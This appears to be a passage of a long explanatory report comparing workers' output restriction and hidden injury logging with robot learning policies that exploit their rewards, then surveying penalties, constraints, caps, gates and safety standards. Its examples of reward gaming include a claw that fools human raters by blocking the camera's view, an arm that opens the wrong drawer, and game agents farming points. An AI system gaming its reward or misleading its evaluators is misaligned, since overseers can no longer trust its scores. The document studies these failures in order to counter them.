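| Too little rest | Overheated motors | Temperature sensors in the motors | Cumulative | Weak: warnings and a stress test |
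| Bad falls and broken bones | Falls and hard landings | Motion sensors for the fall; extra sensors for the force | Rare; unsensed | Strong in simulation; impulse only on a real robot |
| No spare seconds for a jammed bolt | Failure after a small disturbance | Deliberate disturbances at several speeds | Rare | Moderate, mostly from simulation |
| Tasks left out of the standard time | Human help, resets and clearing up | A log of every minute people spend | Borne by someone else | Moderate: 98% success with an operator, 34 to 76% alone |
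| Injuries to others on the line | Collisions, and faster work for people nearby | Distance and force sensors; injury records | Rare; delayed; borne by someone else | Weak for learned policies; moderate from warehouse records |
| Physical exertion | Electricity use | A power meter | Left out of the score | Weak: some rewards charge for it |
| Noise at work | Noise from motors and footsteps | Microphones where people are | Cumulative; borne by someone else | None from the tests above |

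## How do people and robots satisfy a measure without doing the job?

When a robot drops a plate onto its target and breaks it, the score correctly records that the plate reached the target but omits the breakage. A score can also be false. For example, a worker who could drill 20 parts an hour makes only 10 when someone is timing him, and a robot earns the reward for opening a drawer after opening the wrong one. Adding penalties for omitted harms such as breakage doesn't help in these cases, because the measurement of the job itself is wrong.

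### Why workers hid how fast they could go

Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, called deliberately slow work "soldiering" and estimated that many men did only a third to a half of a proper day's work. He attributed some of this to laziness, but most of it to a sensible calculation. Employers had in mind what each class of worker ought to earn in a day. When a man on piece-rate pay earned more than that, his employer lowered the price per piece, and he had to work harder for his old pay. After two or three such cuts, he made sure his employer never found out how fast the job could be done.

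Donald Roy, a doctoral student in sociology, later recorded this while working as a drill operator in an American machine shop for eleven months in 1944 and 1945. He kept a diary and told neither the managers nor his workmates that he was studying them. He describes those months in *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000), the French translation of his 1952 article.

The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed 85 cents an hour. Jack Starkey, an experienced operator, told Roy that $1.29 an hour was the most he could safely turn in. If Starkey turned in $1.50, he said, the engineers would arrive the next day, retime the job and halve the price, and he would be working for 85 cents instead of his usual $1.25. On those figures, working faster would earn him an extra $2 in one eight-hour shift and cost him $3.20 in every later shift on that job.

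Roy's own piecework earnings show the effect:

| Value of work turned in per hour | Share of Roy's piecework hours |
|---|---|
| Under 35 cents | 7.7% |
| 35 to 54 cents | 21.8% |
| 55 to 84 cents | 13.3% |
| Below 85 cents, exact figure unknown | 7.7% |
| 85 cents to $1.14 | 6.6% |
| $1.15 to $1.24 | 6.1% |
| $1.25 to $1.34 | 36.7% |
| $1.35 or more | 0.1% |

Roy's hourly output had two peaks, whereas an ordinary mix of easy and hard jobs would probably have given one broad hump. The upper peak sits at the limit Starkey described. Of the hours in which Roy turned in at least 85 cents' worth of work, 64 per cent fell between $1.25 and $1.29 and another 10 per cent just over the limit, between $1.30 and $1.34. He spent only an hour and a half above $1.34 in ten months. The lower peak comes from the guaranteed 85 cents an hour. An operator who expected to make 95 cents an hour on a job saw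 little point in straining for an extra 10 cents, so he slowed to a pace worth perhaps 50 cents and collected the guaranteed 85.

On the jobs where he reached the limit, Roy was idle for an average of 1.39 hours per eight-hour day between March and August, and for just over two hours a day by August. He also used his fastest test runs to estimate a potential loss of 2.9 hours a day. That figure is less reliable because he couldn't always keep up the test pace. On one job he worked at a rate of $2.55 an hour during a one-hour test but averaged $2.04 over a full day.

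The operators also kept finished parts in a private reserve and turned them in on later days when they needed them. One night in March, Roy made 89 parts, added 40 from his reserve and turned in 129. *Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019) compares Roy's study with similar ones and treats such practices as a reasoned response to the way managers used pay rates. Holding back output also gave workers some slack in case production changed.

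Slow work distorted the record most during time studies, because the results set the piecework price. While the engineers were studying a job on gear parts, Roy took his workmates' advice not to hurry and made 64 in a day. The next day, after the price was set, he made 150 in seven and a half hours. Practice may explain some of the difference.

On a hinge part, Starkey and the men who shared his machine held output to two or three an hour for months, until the price per piece rose from 23 cents to 31. One of them, Al McCann, had said that each piece took 16 minutes. A few weeks later he gave up on another rise, turned up the machine's speed and finished his day's quota in six hours, at about 11 minutes a piece. An analyst could have timed the 16 minutes accurately and still set the wrong standard time.

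Roy's workmates talked constantly about rate cuts, but he pointed out that this did not prove that fear of cuts made them hold back. To find out, someone would have to remove the fear and see whether output rose. Operators did tell him about real cuts, including one that followed a contest between two men who had pushed their earnings on a job up to $1.65 an hour. But Pendleton and colleagues note that Roy also saw men slow down when they could safely have earned more, which fear of a cut cannot explain.

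### How an injury stays off the log

Managers can hold down a count of injuries much as operators hold down a count of parts. American employers must record any work injury that leads to lost days, restricted duties, a transfer or treatment beyond first aid. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, lists 14 kinds of first aid, including hot or cold packs and over-the-counter painkillers. Whether a sore shoulder counts therefore depends partly on how someone treats it. An employer can leave it off the log if the worker only uses an ice pack, but must record it if a doctor writes a prescription.

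The Senate HELP Committee's staff suspected that Amazon's on-site first-aid rooms, known as AMCARE, were keeping injuries off the log in this way. One warehouse safety manager told the staff that "the minute someone gets sent out, it becomes recordable". A 2022 slide appeared to recommend giving an injured worker light duties only on the day of the injury, since such a short restriction does not have to be logged.

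The staff had asked workers to come forward, so they probably heard more from people with complaints. OSHA's inspections are better evidence. At a warehouse in Texas, inspectors grew suspicious because the recorded injury rate was much lower than at comparable sites. The warehouse had listed only 7 per cent of its 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 as recordable. More than half of the injured workers had visited the first-aid room at least twice, and under OSHA's guidance, repeated treatment of the same injury counts as medical care, even if each visit involves only ice. At a warehouse in New York, inspectors found 11 injuries from about six weeks that had needed more than first aid and were missing from the log.

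Amazon replied that there was "no truth to the notion" that it deters people from reporting injuries or seeing outside doctors, and called the recording failures "one-off clerical errors". It also said that it logs every injury internally, however small. Such logging is a fair reason to expect a large gap between all injuries and recordable ones, so the 7 per cent is weak evidence unless we know how many of the 476 were minor cuts. The logging does not explain the 11 cases in New York.

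The committee's staff counted recording violations at at least 20 Amazon sites since 2022. That is a lot of sites if the errors were isolated, although the company has more than a thousand warehouses. The citations alone don't show whether the cause was carelessness or policy, because careless clerks would also record some injuries unnecessarily, and inspectors looking for missing injuries would have little reason to cite those. The staff concluded from the citations, company documents and workers' accounts together that Amazon was willing to preserve an "artificially deflated injury rate" for the sake of its public image.

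Many injuries may have gone unrecorded, which weakens Amazon's claim that its recordable injury rate fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023. The fall is good evidence of a lower injury rate only if the share of injuries recorded stayed about the same. Amazon's total injury rate would help settle the matter, but Amazon did not supply the recent figures the committee asked for.

When operators hide output, the company loses some parts. If first-aid staff delay referrals to keep an injury count low, injured people wait longer for a doctor, so pressure on a safety measure can do harm.

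### The wrong drawer

A robot's score can go wrong in a similar way, as it did for the simulated arm that learned to open the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues trained the arm in five runs using Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded from eight video frames. In another five runs, the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. The arm made 5,040 attempts in each run, and Luo and colleagues then tested every resulting policy from the same 512 starting conditions.

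Successes rose under both rewards, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 percentage points more under Robometer than under the other reward, give or take 3.8. With a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, the difference was 9.7 points. On the real arm, the difference was 14.2 points, though with 120 trials for each reward the plausible range was about 4 to 25.

Before trusting a reward model, engineers commonly check whether the robot's success rate rises during training, which it did here, and whether the model can tell successes from failures. To test the latter, they can draw random pairs of one success and one failure and measure how often the success gets the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Robometer scored 0.85, which looks good.

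That figure combines two very different results. About 17 per cent of the untrained arm's failures were wrong drawers, and on those Robometer did little better than guessing, at 0.54. The other 83 per cent were mostly attempts in which the arm achieved very little, and Robometer's result there works out at about 0.91:

overall result = 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

The common, easy failures therefore hid a failure that training was about to make more frequent. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Its scores apparently depended on whether a drawer was open, but not on which drawer the instruction named.

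Replacing the reward model with a person does not remove the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including a 2017 experiment in which people judged video clips of a robot claw that was supposed to grasp objects. The people saw the scene from only one angle, and the claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The experimenters fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

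In another case, researchers looked for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move, and sorted them by how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed it was impossible for both times to be near zero. Then they removed the rule that ended an attempt when the body dropped too low, and the humanoid fell over and pushed itself along on its hips with its feet off the ground. The foot-contact times were accurate, but they no longer described walking. Dharna and colleagues chose cases that were surprising, so their collection can't show how often such things happen.

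### A leg that never left the ground

Engineers also use measures to decide when a robot is ready for a harder task, and these measures can fail in the same way. Bora, whose humanoid had walked with a twisted waist, also tried to teach it to stand on one leg. Training began with a small lift, and a program made the lift larger whenever the robot's average error was below 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. The program averaged the error over ten joints and the whole movement.

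The robot kept both feet on the floor. Its lifting hip missed the target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians, but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, and the program kept increasing the lift. The arithmetic explains why. Bora puts the miss at about 30 per cent of the movement, and it affected one joint in ten:

contribution to the average = 1.03 × 0.3 ÷ 10 = 0.03 radians

If the other nine joints had been perfect, the hip could have been off by more than 8 radians, over a full turn, before the average error reached the limit. A rule against falling did not help either, because a robot with both feet on the floor is unlikely to fall.

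The false passes also hid a mistake in the task. The pose Bora asked for put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that copied it exactly would have fallen over. Bora made seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the random exploration, and none of them got the robot onto one leg. Once Bora corrected the pose, playing the movement back was enough to keep the raised foot off the ground throughout.

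Even the measured height of the foot was misleading. Training adds random movements so that the robot tries new things, and these tipped the foot onto its toe while it was still carrying weight. The logged height was 61 to 69 per cent of the intended height, but without the random movements the policy did not lift the foot at all.

Bora's other example went wrong without any training pressure. To test balance, a program started a group of simulated robots together, let them walk for a fixed time and then pushed them all at once. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88 per cent of them, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50 per cent. The robots had started in step, so each push hit all of them at the same point in their stride. Adding more robots would have made the results more precise without correcting this bias.

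When Bora pushed each robot at a random moment, the results made sense. Averaged over four directions, 3 per cent of the walking robots fell at 0.5 metres per second and 47 per cent at 2. All of this comes from one author and one simulated robot, but neither flaw is peculiar to that robot, because any average over many joints can hide one bad joint and a test that always comes at the same point in a cycle can mislead.

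### Which remedies carry over?

Starkey held back because he expected the engineers to use a high figure against him. If the committee is right, Amazon's first-aid staff also knew what a high figure would mean for their managers. The robot arm had no such expectations. Training made high-scoring outcomes more common, and opening the wrong drawer was one of them. Dharna and colleagues similarly point out that programs that piled up points in a video game without making progress did not know that anyone disapproved.

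This difference affects which remedies can work. Starkey might have worked at full speed if he had believed a promise never to cut the rate. NUMMI's policy against layoffs gave workers a similar reason to share quicker methods. No promise would change what the arm does. Better measurement alone would have helped with the claw, but a better stopwatch would have given Starkey more reason to hide his real pace.

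Independent checks can work for both people and robots. OSHA compared the warehouse's injury log with the first-aid room's own records, and Luo and colleagues compared Robometer's scores with the positions of the simulated drawers. On a real robot, a person can watch the videos and label what happened. Luo and colleagues recommend doing this before training starts, then checking whether wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts. It was right in all nine of their studies, seven of them predicted in advance, but it can only find failures that someone has thought to label.

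Unusually good results are worth checking first. OSHA looked into the Texas warehouse because its injury rate was so low. Bora's program increased the lift seven times, nearly as often as its timer allowed, and never refused. A test that everyone passes does not show who is competent, so Bora recommends counting refusals.

Worst-case measures are also useful for both robots and workplaces. Bora replaced the average error with the largest error in any joint that the movement uses, which would have revealed the hip problem at once. A company's average injury rate can likewise hide one dangerous warehouse. The wording of the measure matters. One of Bora's programs reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, although it was meant to support a claim about every direction. The result looked good even though 38 per cent of the robots fell when pushed from another side.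 One faulty sensor reading can set a worst-case figure, so Bora averages the largest error over many attempts to make it steadier.

It also helps to inspect the physical result. Bora now counts a foot as lifted only if it carries less than 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. For injuries, the equivalent would be to have an outside clinician examine the shoulder instead of relying on a log that depends on how someone treated it. Random timing helps in both settings, since an unannounced inspection or a push at a random moment is less likely to catch only the good part of the cycle.

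One effective remedy works only for robots in simulation. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues copied the final scene, returned every object that the instruction did not mention to its starting position, and gave Robometer new pictures. In these pictures, an arm that had opened the wrong drawer seemed to have done almost nothing. Training on the new scores raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On the real arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for policies trained on the original scores. But the same reset would also stand a toppled glass upright before the reward model scored the scene, so a designer using it would have to measure damage separately.

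## How can a robot's reward be made to count the missing costs?

Suppose a robot arm moves clean plates from a dishwasher to a shelf. It earns 10 points for each plate on the shelf and loses 1 point for each second. Lowering a plate gently takes 5 seconds and dropping it takes 1, so dropping saves 4 points. Dropping also does 3 points of damage to the plate, which the reward leaves out. Training will produce an arm that drops plates, as it did in the simulation that Balaji and colleagues ran.

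An engineer who knows about the damage can penalize it, limit it, stop rewarding the extra speed, or reward the robot only for undamaged plates.

### A price for each broken plate

The simplest of these is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward for an unwanted effect. Write w for its weight:

reward = 10 for a placed plate − seconds taken − w × damage

A gentle placement earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, and a drop earns 10 − 1 − 3w. The gentle placement scores higher only if w is above 4/3. The best policy changes abruptly from dropping every plate at a weight of 1.3 to dropping none at 1.4.

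If a broken plate really costs 3 points, in the same units as the time, then the correct weight is 1 and the arm should drop the plates. An owner who finds that absurd probably has another cost in mind, such as sweeping up the pieces. Adding 2 points to the damage for sweeping would make dropping the plates no longer worthwhile at a weight of 1, and anyone reading the reward later could see why.

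Under a penalty of any weight, the robot can still gain reward by causing damage if doing so saves enough time. At a weight of 2, the arm loses 6 points for a broken plate. If it needs 8 seconds to put a plate gently on a high shelf and 1 second to toss it there, tossing saves 7 points, so the arm will learn to toss even if the plate breaks. With a higher weight, damage has to save more time to be worthwhile, but it isn't ruled out. That is reasonable for breaking cheap plates but not for injuring someone's fingers.

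Damage that happens only sometimes needs a much higher weight. If the quick placement breaks one plate in ten, the expected damage is 0.3, and the weight has to exceed 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13, to prevent it.

A penalty can also start before anything breaks. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) describes an arm that pushes pegs into holes and begins to lose reward at a set margin below its force limit. With a limit of 20 newtons, for example, the penalty might start at 16 and grow with the square of the force above 16. This lets the arm learn from a gradually increasing penalty before it exceeds the limit.

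### When the robot stops touching things

In the earlier parcel example, doubling the correct weight on damage lost only a quarter of the value. A heavy penalty can do much more harm while a robot is still learning. Suppose the weight on plate damage is 10 and the untrained arm breaks 60 per cent of the plates it tries to lower gently. An average attempt earns 10 − 5 − 0.6 × 30 = −13 points. Standing still until a 10-second time limit earns −10, so training will favour standing still. Lowering plates gently without breaking any would still be the best behaviour, earning 5 points at any weight, but the penalty makes the arm unlikely to learn it.

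In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) produced this failure on purpose by greatly increasing the collision penalties in a task where a robot arm had to press a button. Policies trained with an existing method stopped touching the button, and their total reward was close to zero. Braun and colleagues' own method first searches for whole movements that work, then trains policies from them. Under the same penalties, it also lost some reward, but all its policies pressed the button. The result comes from a single task, but it suggests that a robot can tolerate a heavier penalty if it has already found a way to do the job.

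Some engineers avoid the problem by limiting the penalty. In *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), a robot loses reward for stalling after a check shows that its task is unfinished, but it never loses more than half the reward for a success, so every success outranks every failure. This limit is sensible for stalling but would be a mistake for damage, because an arm that smashed nine plates and shelved the tenth would outrank one that stopped to avoid breaking any.

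### A limit on average damage

A constraint is a limit that no gain in reward may buy off. The engineer might ask for the fastest placement that keeps average damage at or below 0.3 per plate. Training still puts a weight on damage, called a multiplier, but a program adjusts it after each round. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, start from the standard rule:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step × (average damage − limit), but never below 0

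With a step of 0.2, and an arm that always learns the best policy for the current multiplier, the plates would go like this:

| Round | Multiplier | Points lost by a drop | What the arm does | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Drops | 3 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.62 | Drops | 3 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 3.24 | Drops | 3 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 4.86 | Lowers gently | 0 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 4.68 | Lowers gently | 0 |
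| 9 | 1.32 | 3.96 | Drops | 3 |

The multiplier reached the right weight, 4/3, without anyone having to work it out, but it does not stay there. A round of dropping raises it by 0.54 and a gentle round lowers it by 0.06, so in the long run the arm drops plates in one round in ten, and its average damage is exactly 0.3, the limit. A real policy changes more gradually, but Ding and colleagues also describe multipliers that overshoot and swing. They damp the swings by adding a penalty on the square of any excess and, in a second version, by also adjusting the multiplier according to how fast the violations are rising or falling.

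An average limit also permits rare disasters. An arm meets the limit of 0.3 if it scratches every plate slightly, if it breaks one in ten, or if it starts a fire once in 10,000 plates and does 3,000 points of damage. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) likewise criticizes limits on expected cost for leaving "occasional but critical violations". An engineer can set a separate, much lower limit for serious damage, but training can enforce it only if serious damage happens often enough for the program to estimate its rate.

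### Do constraints work better than penalties?

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) compared several methods on a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot. The robot was rewarded for forward speed, and its body was not supposed to tilt more than about 10 degrees at any time during training.

| Method | Final speed | Going over the tilt limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed only | 0.6 m/s | Estimated chance of 85% |
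| Fixed penalty | 0.3 m/s | 3 times in 25,000 steps |
| Switch to reducing tilt when it is too high | 0.3 m/s | Never in 25,000 steps |
| Their method, ROGER | 0.6 m/s | Once in 50,000 steps |

ROGER changes the weights as the robot moves. With one limit, its rule comes down to:

weight on speed = 1 − (tilt ÷ limit)²

The rest of the weight goes to the tilt penalty. Speed has a weight of 0.75 at half the permitted tilt and zero at the limit. The formula uses a cautious estimate of tilt to leave room for random movements during training.

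A slower multiplier method did worse than the fixed penalty, with tilts of around 20 degrees and an estimated 2 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong think the delay may be the cause, since a multiplier that starts near zero takes several updates to become large enough. The plate arm likewise dropped plates for three rounds before its multiplier passed 4/3. This happened in simulation, but the owner of a real robot would have to pay for the broken plates.

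The fixed penalty's good safety record came from a search over many settings, and ROGER's own inventors ran the comparison that favours it. Their real robot learned to walk in five trials of about an hour each without falling, although it took short steps and kept its feet low. ROGER did not prevent falls in a simulated one-legged hopper, which is much less stable. It also handles only limits on what the robot can sense about its own body, so it could not yet protect a plate.

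Ding and colleagues found that direct penalties could be too strict on one limit and too lenient on another in the same robot. They trained another simulated four-legged robot under limits on joint angle, speed and torque. With a penalty-based method, the joints exceeded the angle limit in 0.17 per cent of samples, far below the permitted 1 per cent, but exceeded the speed limit in 0.11 per cent, just above the permitted 0.1 per cent. The constrained method allowed more angle violations, stayed within the permitted rates for both angle and speed, and earned about 7 per cent more reward. But it was unreliable, and even its improved version clearly met all three limits in two of five training runs that differed only in their random starting points. It narrowly missed in one run and failed in the other two.

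Their test on a real arm gave more encouraging results on force, though it didn't compare a constraint with a penalty. The arm had to fit a gear onto a shaft. One policy learned in simulation under a limit of 15 newtons of contact force, which it could exceed in at most 0.2 per cent of samples. The other had no penalty or limit for force. In 20 attempts each, the policy trained with the limit succeeded 16 times and the other 6. Among the successes, the average peak force was 28.7 newtons with the limit and 53.4 without it.

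The limited arm took 11.3 seconds on average and the other arm 9.1, so a manager who looked only at cycle time would have picked the wrong one. If failures took as long as successes, the limited arm would fit about four gears a minute and the other about two. Counting a side effect seems to have helped with the job itself here, presumably because an arm that pushes more gently is less likely to jam the gear. But the limited arm's average peak force was still nearly twice 15 newtons. Ding and colleagues call their constraints soft, and say that performance on the real arm depends heavily on how accurate the simulation is.

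### A standard time for the robot

The engineer can also remove the reason for dropping plates, by paying nothing for speed beyond a standard time. With a standard of 5 seconds, a plate that takes 1 second earns no more than one that takes 5. Dropping then saves no points, and any penalty above zero is enough to prevent it. If S is the standard time in seconds, and no longer than the gentle placement takes, the weight has to exceed:

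w = (5 − S) ÷ 3

A standard of 4 seconds requires a weight above 1/3, and a standard of 2 seconds requires a weight above 1. The closer the standard is to the time careful work takes, the less it matters whether the engineer has set the right penalty for damage. This is useful because the time is usually much easier to measure than the damage.

A cap on the reward for speed works roughly like a worker's allowance, because both leave some time that no one is rewarded for removing. The arm can use that time to let a plate settle or to correct a bad grip. Both also depend on someone's judgement of normal work. If an engineer times the arm only on the lowest shelf, the standard will be too short for the highest one, and the arm will again gain by tossing plates onto it.

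Under the cap, a placement that is both faster and gentle earns nothing extra, so training doesn't favor finding one. The engineer can look for one separately, check the plates and then shorten the standard time. Workers treated this way learned to hide their speed, but a robot has no pay to protect. The cap alone also doesn't protect the plates. Unless the reward includes a penalty as well, dropping a plate earns as much as lowering it, and chance or some small effect elsewhere in the reward will decide which the robot learns. The case for a cap rests mostly on arithmetic so far, although walking robots already lose reward for exceeding a commanded speed.

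### Paying only for safe work

With a gate, the robot earns the 10 points only if damage stays below a stated limit. The gentle placement still earns 5 points, but the drop now earns −1, and saving more time cannot raise that score much. On the high shelf, the gentle placement earns 2 points and the toss −1, so the gate prevents a toss that a penalty with a weight of 2 would have allowed.

The gate stops working if careful work takes too long. A placement that needs 12 seconds earns −2, which is worse than dropping the plate at once. The 10 points therefore have to exceed the time penalty for the slowest careful placement. A gate also ignores damage below the limit and treats all damage above it as equally bad. If one gate applies to a whole stack, an arm that has already broken one plate has no incentive to protect the others unless the reward also includes a small penalty for damage.

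Some teams use a gate that acts during an attempt. In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), a robot that violates a limit has some chance of losing all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The method needs no penalty weights, which are hard to tune. But *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this can encourage violations when the total reward is negative. Suppose a robot earns 1 point at some step for progress and loses 3 for using power, for a total of −2. If a violation has a 50 per cent chance of cancelling the reward, the expected total is −1, so breaking the limit halves the loss. This is likely to matter in practice, because violent movements tend both to use a lot of power and to break limits. The remedy is to replace the penalty for high power with a reward for low power, so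 that every term is zero or more and losing reward can never help.

Tayal and Nambi put the gate in the training procedure instead. A second network uses camera images to estimate how unsafe the robot's worst future moment will be if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Training focuses only on the task while the network predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only on getting back to safety when it doesn't. For the plate arm, this would mean training for speed while the plate is well supported and only for saving the plate once it starts to tip.

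They compared the gate with an adjustable penalty that used the same safety network, on a simulated wheeled robot crossing a cluttered room. The robot reached its goal without any violation in 54 per cent of attempts with the gate and 33 per cent with the penalty, so even with the gate nearly half the attempts failed or broke a limit. The average safety cost was only slightly lower with the gate, at 6.9 compared with 7.8. They made this comparison in just one of their five simulated settings.

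The quality of the danger signal mattered as much as the gate. When the network learned only from whether the robot had collided, rather than from graded judgements of how close it was to trouble, safe successes fell from 54 to 31 per cent and the safety cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8. The robot had become safer mainly by holding back, like the arms that did not touch the button. But in one of the other settings, where a robot fetched objects, the collision signal gave more safe successes than the graded one.

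### Limits that training cannot change

Penalties, constraints, caps and gates all act through training, so the robot can still do something dangerous in a situation it did not meet in training. *VLSA* (2025) therefore adds a separate layer that enforces explicit limits while the robot runs, without retraining its model. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) similarly limits the force used by an arm that fits industrial connectors. The limit is high in free air and drops as soon as the arm touches something.

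ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, also sets limits from outside the reward. Its 2025 edition includes rules for robots that share a space with people, which ISO had earlier published as a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. Installers can follow these rules by making the robot stop before anyone reaches it. Leaving out margins for measurement error, the distance they need is roughly:

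distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm moving at 1 metre a second, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to brake. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and about 0.15 while braking, so it must begin reacting when the person is about 0.9 metres away. A faster arm needs more room, so the rule links speed to danger without using the reward.

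Installers can also allow contact but limit its force and pressure, with different limits for different parts of the body. ISO/TS 15066 limits steady force on an arm to about 150 newtons. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites the specification in judging that its simulated scratching robot, which pressed about 20 times as hard as this limit, would have caused severe pain.

These rules protect people from being hit or crushed, but they don't protect objects such as plates. The simulated wine glass in the damage tests had a threshold of 15 newtons, so an arm that stays below 150 newtons can still break it. The contact limits also don't cover how often a worker beside the robot has to reach and lift. And the standard is written for industry, while many of the newest policies are meant for homes.

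An outside limit is also only as good as its model of the contact. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) notes that brief forces and uncertain friction make precise constraints difficult to write. A survey by Kim and colleagues found limited evidence for safety methods that act through the policy, and weak formal support for any method in long tasks with a lot of contact. Engineers therefore have good reason to use both a trained limit and an outside one.

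### Counting the work of the person next to the robot

Suppose someone dries and inspects each plate before the arm shelves it. If the arm speeds up from 12 plates a minute to 18, that person has to handle 18 a minute. If a second person shares the work, each handles 9. The arm shelves the same number of plates either way, just as poultry plants with the same line speed had very different handling rates.

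A cap can include the difference:

plates that earn reward per minute = the smaller of (plates placed) and (people × agreed handling rate)

If the agreed rate is 12 plates a minute, an arm working with one person earns no reward for exceeding it. With two people, all 18 plates count. The owner can still have the extra output, but has to provide the staff for it.

This suggestion is untested, and most of the difficulty lies in agreeing on the rate of 12. That rate should come from measurements of strain and from the people doing the work, not from their current pace or from the existing level of injuries, which Amazon's Soteria team used. The robot also needs an accurate count of the people present. If a colleague leaves for an hour and nobody updates the program, the remaining person could face 18 plates a minute while the reward records 9.

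### How can engineers find costs they have not thought of?

All these methods need someone to know that plates break. Engineers usually find this out by writing a reward, training a policy, watching it and changing the reward. Language models can now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round in which a model wrote eight rewards for a simulated arm that had to press a button. The policies trained on these rewards had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent. The program kept the best reward, and the model revised it using records of the training.

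That October 2026 study tested 30 ways of improving the procedure, and only four, all simple, clearly helped: keeping the version of the policy that scored best during training, summarising the feedback, judging rewards by task success, and showing the model its last few attempts. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the revisions mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. Such a procedure might well change the weight on plate damage from 1.3 to 1.4, but it is much less likely to add a damage term to a reward that has none, unless the feedback mentions broken plates.

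Watching the robot reveals only some of the missing costs. Two of the researchers rated how well the robots in a set of videos had completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for simple tabletop jobs, but only 0.36 for care tasks such as scratching an itch. Contact force is hard to see, so a person or a model judging the video can easily approve a robot that is hurting someone. The raters did notice odd movement. Nine of the 67 policies trained on two humanoid tasks earned more than three-quarters of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The study had only two raters, but odd movement is easy to look for and may be a sign that the reward has left something out.

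Force and temperature sensors can detect what a camera misses, but engineers fit sensors for the harms they expect. A general inspection can also find harms they didn't expect. Someone who examines a random sample of plates, the shelf and the arm every evening, without seeing the robot's scores, may notice a scratched worktop that nobody had planned to measure. The secret inspectors in the Fujian factories were useful for the same reason.

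The number of inspections limits what a clean record can prove. If the true rate of chipped plates were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 3,000 placements. An inspector who finds none in 3,000 can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For rarer harms, a company would have to combine incident logs from all its robots. The people who keep the logs should not be worse off for reporting an accident, or they may leave some out.

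Workers who can stop the machine provide another source of information. In *Res-HIL* (2026), when a person takes over from the robot, the program subtracts a penalty from the rewards for the steps just before. The penalty is largest for the last step and shrinks for earlier ones, which are less likely to have caused the trouble. Going back from the last step, the penalties might be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the first few interventions in an attempt count, so that the penalties don't overwhelm the reward for success.

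An operator who grabs the controls because a plate is about to hit a child's hand teaches the robot something without having to name the cost, even if nobody wrote a rule about children. But the penalty also makes training favour whatever avoids a stop, and an arm that chips plates out of the operator's sight receives no penalty. Operators may also stop the robot less often if a manager blames them for lost output. At NUMMI, the cord was less useful when supervisors restarted the line without asking why someone had pulled it. Recording the reason for each stop, along with the penalty, would let an engineer find a recurring cost and measure it properly.

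### Why not add a term for everything?

Each new term needs a weight. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong describe walking-robot rewards with as many as 16 terms and 11 separately chosen values, and cite an estimate that adjusting one setting may take four more training runs. Trying three values for each of 11 weights would require testing 177,147 combinations. Nobody tries them all, so the final weights depend partly on where the engineer started and when the robot began to look good enough.

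The terms also interact. Ding and colleagues raised the extra penalty for exceeding their limits to 50 and then 100 times its usual size. At both sizes, the robot exceeded a limit it had met with the usual penalty. They suggest that the large penalty outweighed the rest of the training signal and made the corrections unstable, although retuning another setting might have helped.

Every added term is also a proxy, and training will optimize it too. A reward for quiet placement might teach the arm to muffle a plate against a towel, and a reward for keeping its distance from people might teach it to wait until the kitchen is empty. A short reward has fewer terms to exploit, and an engineer can work out on paper what it will favour, as with the plates. Good hardware can sometimes make up for what a short reward leaves out. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong describe a six-legged robot that was rewarded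 only for speed and learned to walk in 20 minutes without falling, because its extra legs kept it stable.

But the missing costs remain when the reward is short, as the twisted humanoid showed. The engineer can count some of them by setting limits instead of adding another weight. A limit such as 15 newtons or 10 degrees has a physical meaning, so people can argue about it without knowing how the training works. For the plates, a reasonable start would be one reward for shelving, a cap on speed, a constraint on damage and an outside limit on force near people. The engineer can test any further term by training the arm once with it and once without it, then having someone who doesn't know which is which inspect the plates.
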